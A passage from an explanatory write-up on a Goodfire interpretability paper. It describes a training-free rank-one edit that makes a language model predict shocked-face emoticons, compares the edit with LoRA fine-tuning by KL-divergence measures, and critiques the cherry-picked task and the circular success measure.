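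$$u_c \;\rightarrow\; -\alpha\,\frac{u_{\text{o}}}{\lVert u_{\text{o}}\rVert}$$

Here $u_{\text{o}}$ is the row for "o" in the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is presumably there because the match with the reading direction is negative on emoticons. The edit required no training and changed only one rank-one piece of one matrix.

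Goodfire's summary describes the result as a model that predicts all emoticons as shocked faces. The full paper gives no single success rate. It plots the average probability of "o" at several values of α against two measures of off-target effects. Both are KL divergences between the original and the edited model:

- **Nearby text:** the 20 tokens on each side of a token where the subcomponent is causally important, in 50 new examples.
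- **All other text:** tokens from the whole dataset on which the subcomponent is not causally important.

For comparison, the researchers trained LoRAs on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples of emoticons with the text around them. The training rewarded a high probability of "o" after the first character and penalised changes to the other predictions. This is how they compared with the manual edit:

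| | Nearby text | All other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | Better than the edit | No better than the edit |
| LoRA with 947 examples | Better than the edit | Better than the edit |

The LoRAs had an advantage on nearby text because their training penalised changes there. Text from the rest of the dataset is the fairer test, and ten training examples were not enough for a LoRA to beat the manual edit on it. The manual edit is therefore most competitive when labelled examples are scarce. Part of the manual edit's damage may come from the fourth layer, which processes the new direction before it reaches the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a direction chosen to avoid disturbing that layer might do better.

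The paper acknowledges that the task was cherry-picked because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The success measure is also somewhat circular, since it covers only tokens on which the edited subcomponent is active, so an emoticon that it misses can't count as a failure. The edit doesn't change what the other five emoticon subcomponents write, and they may still produce ordinary smiles where number 2359 is inactive. Testing the edit on a separate list of emoticons, collected without the decomposition, would show how many of them it changes.
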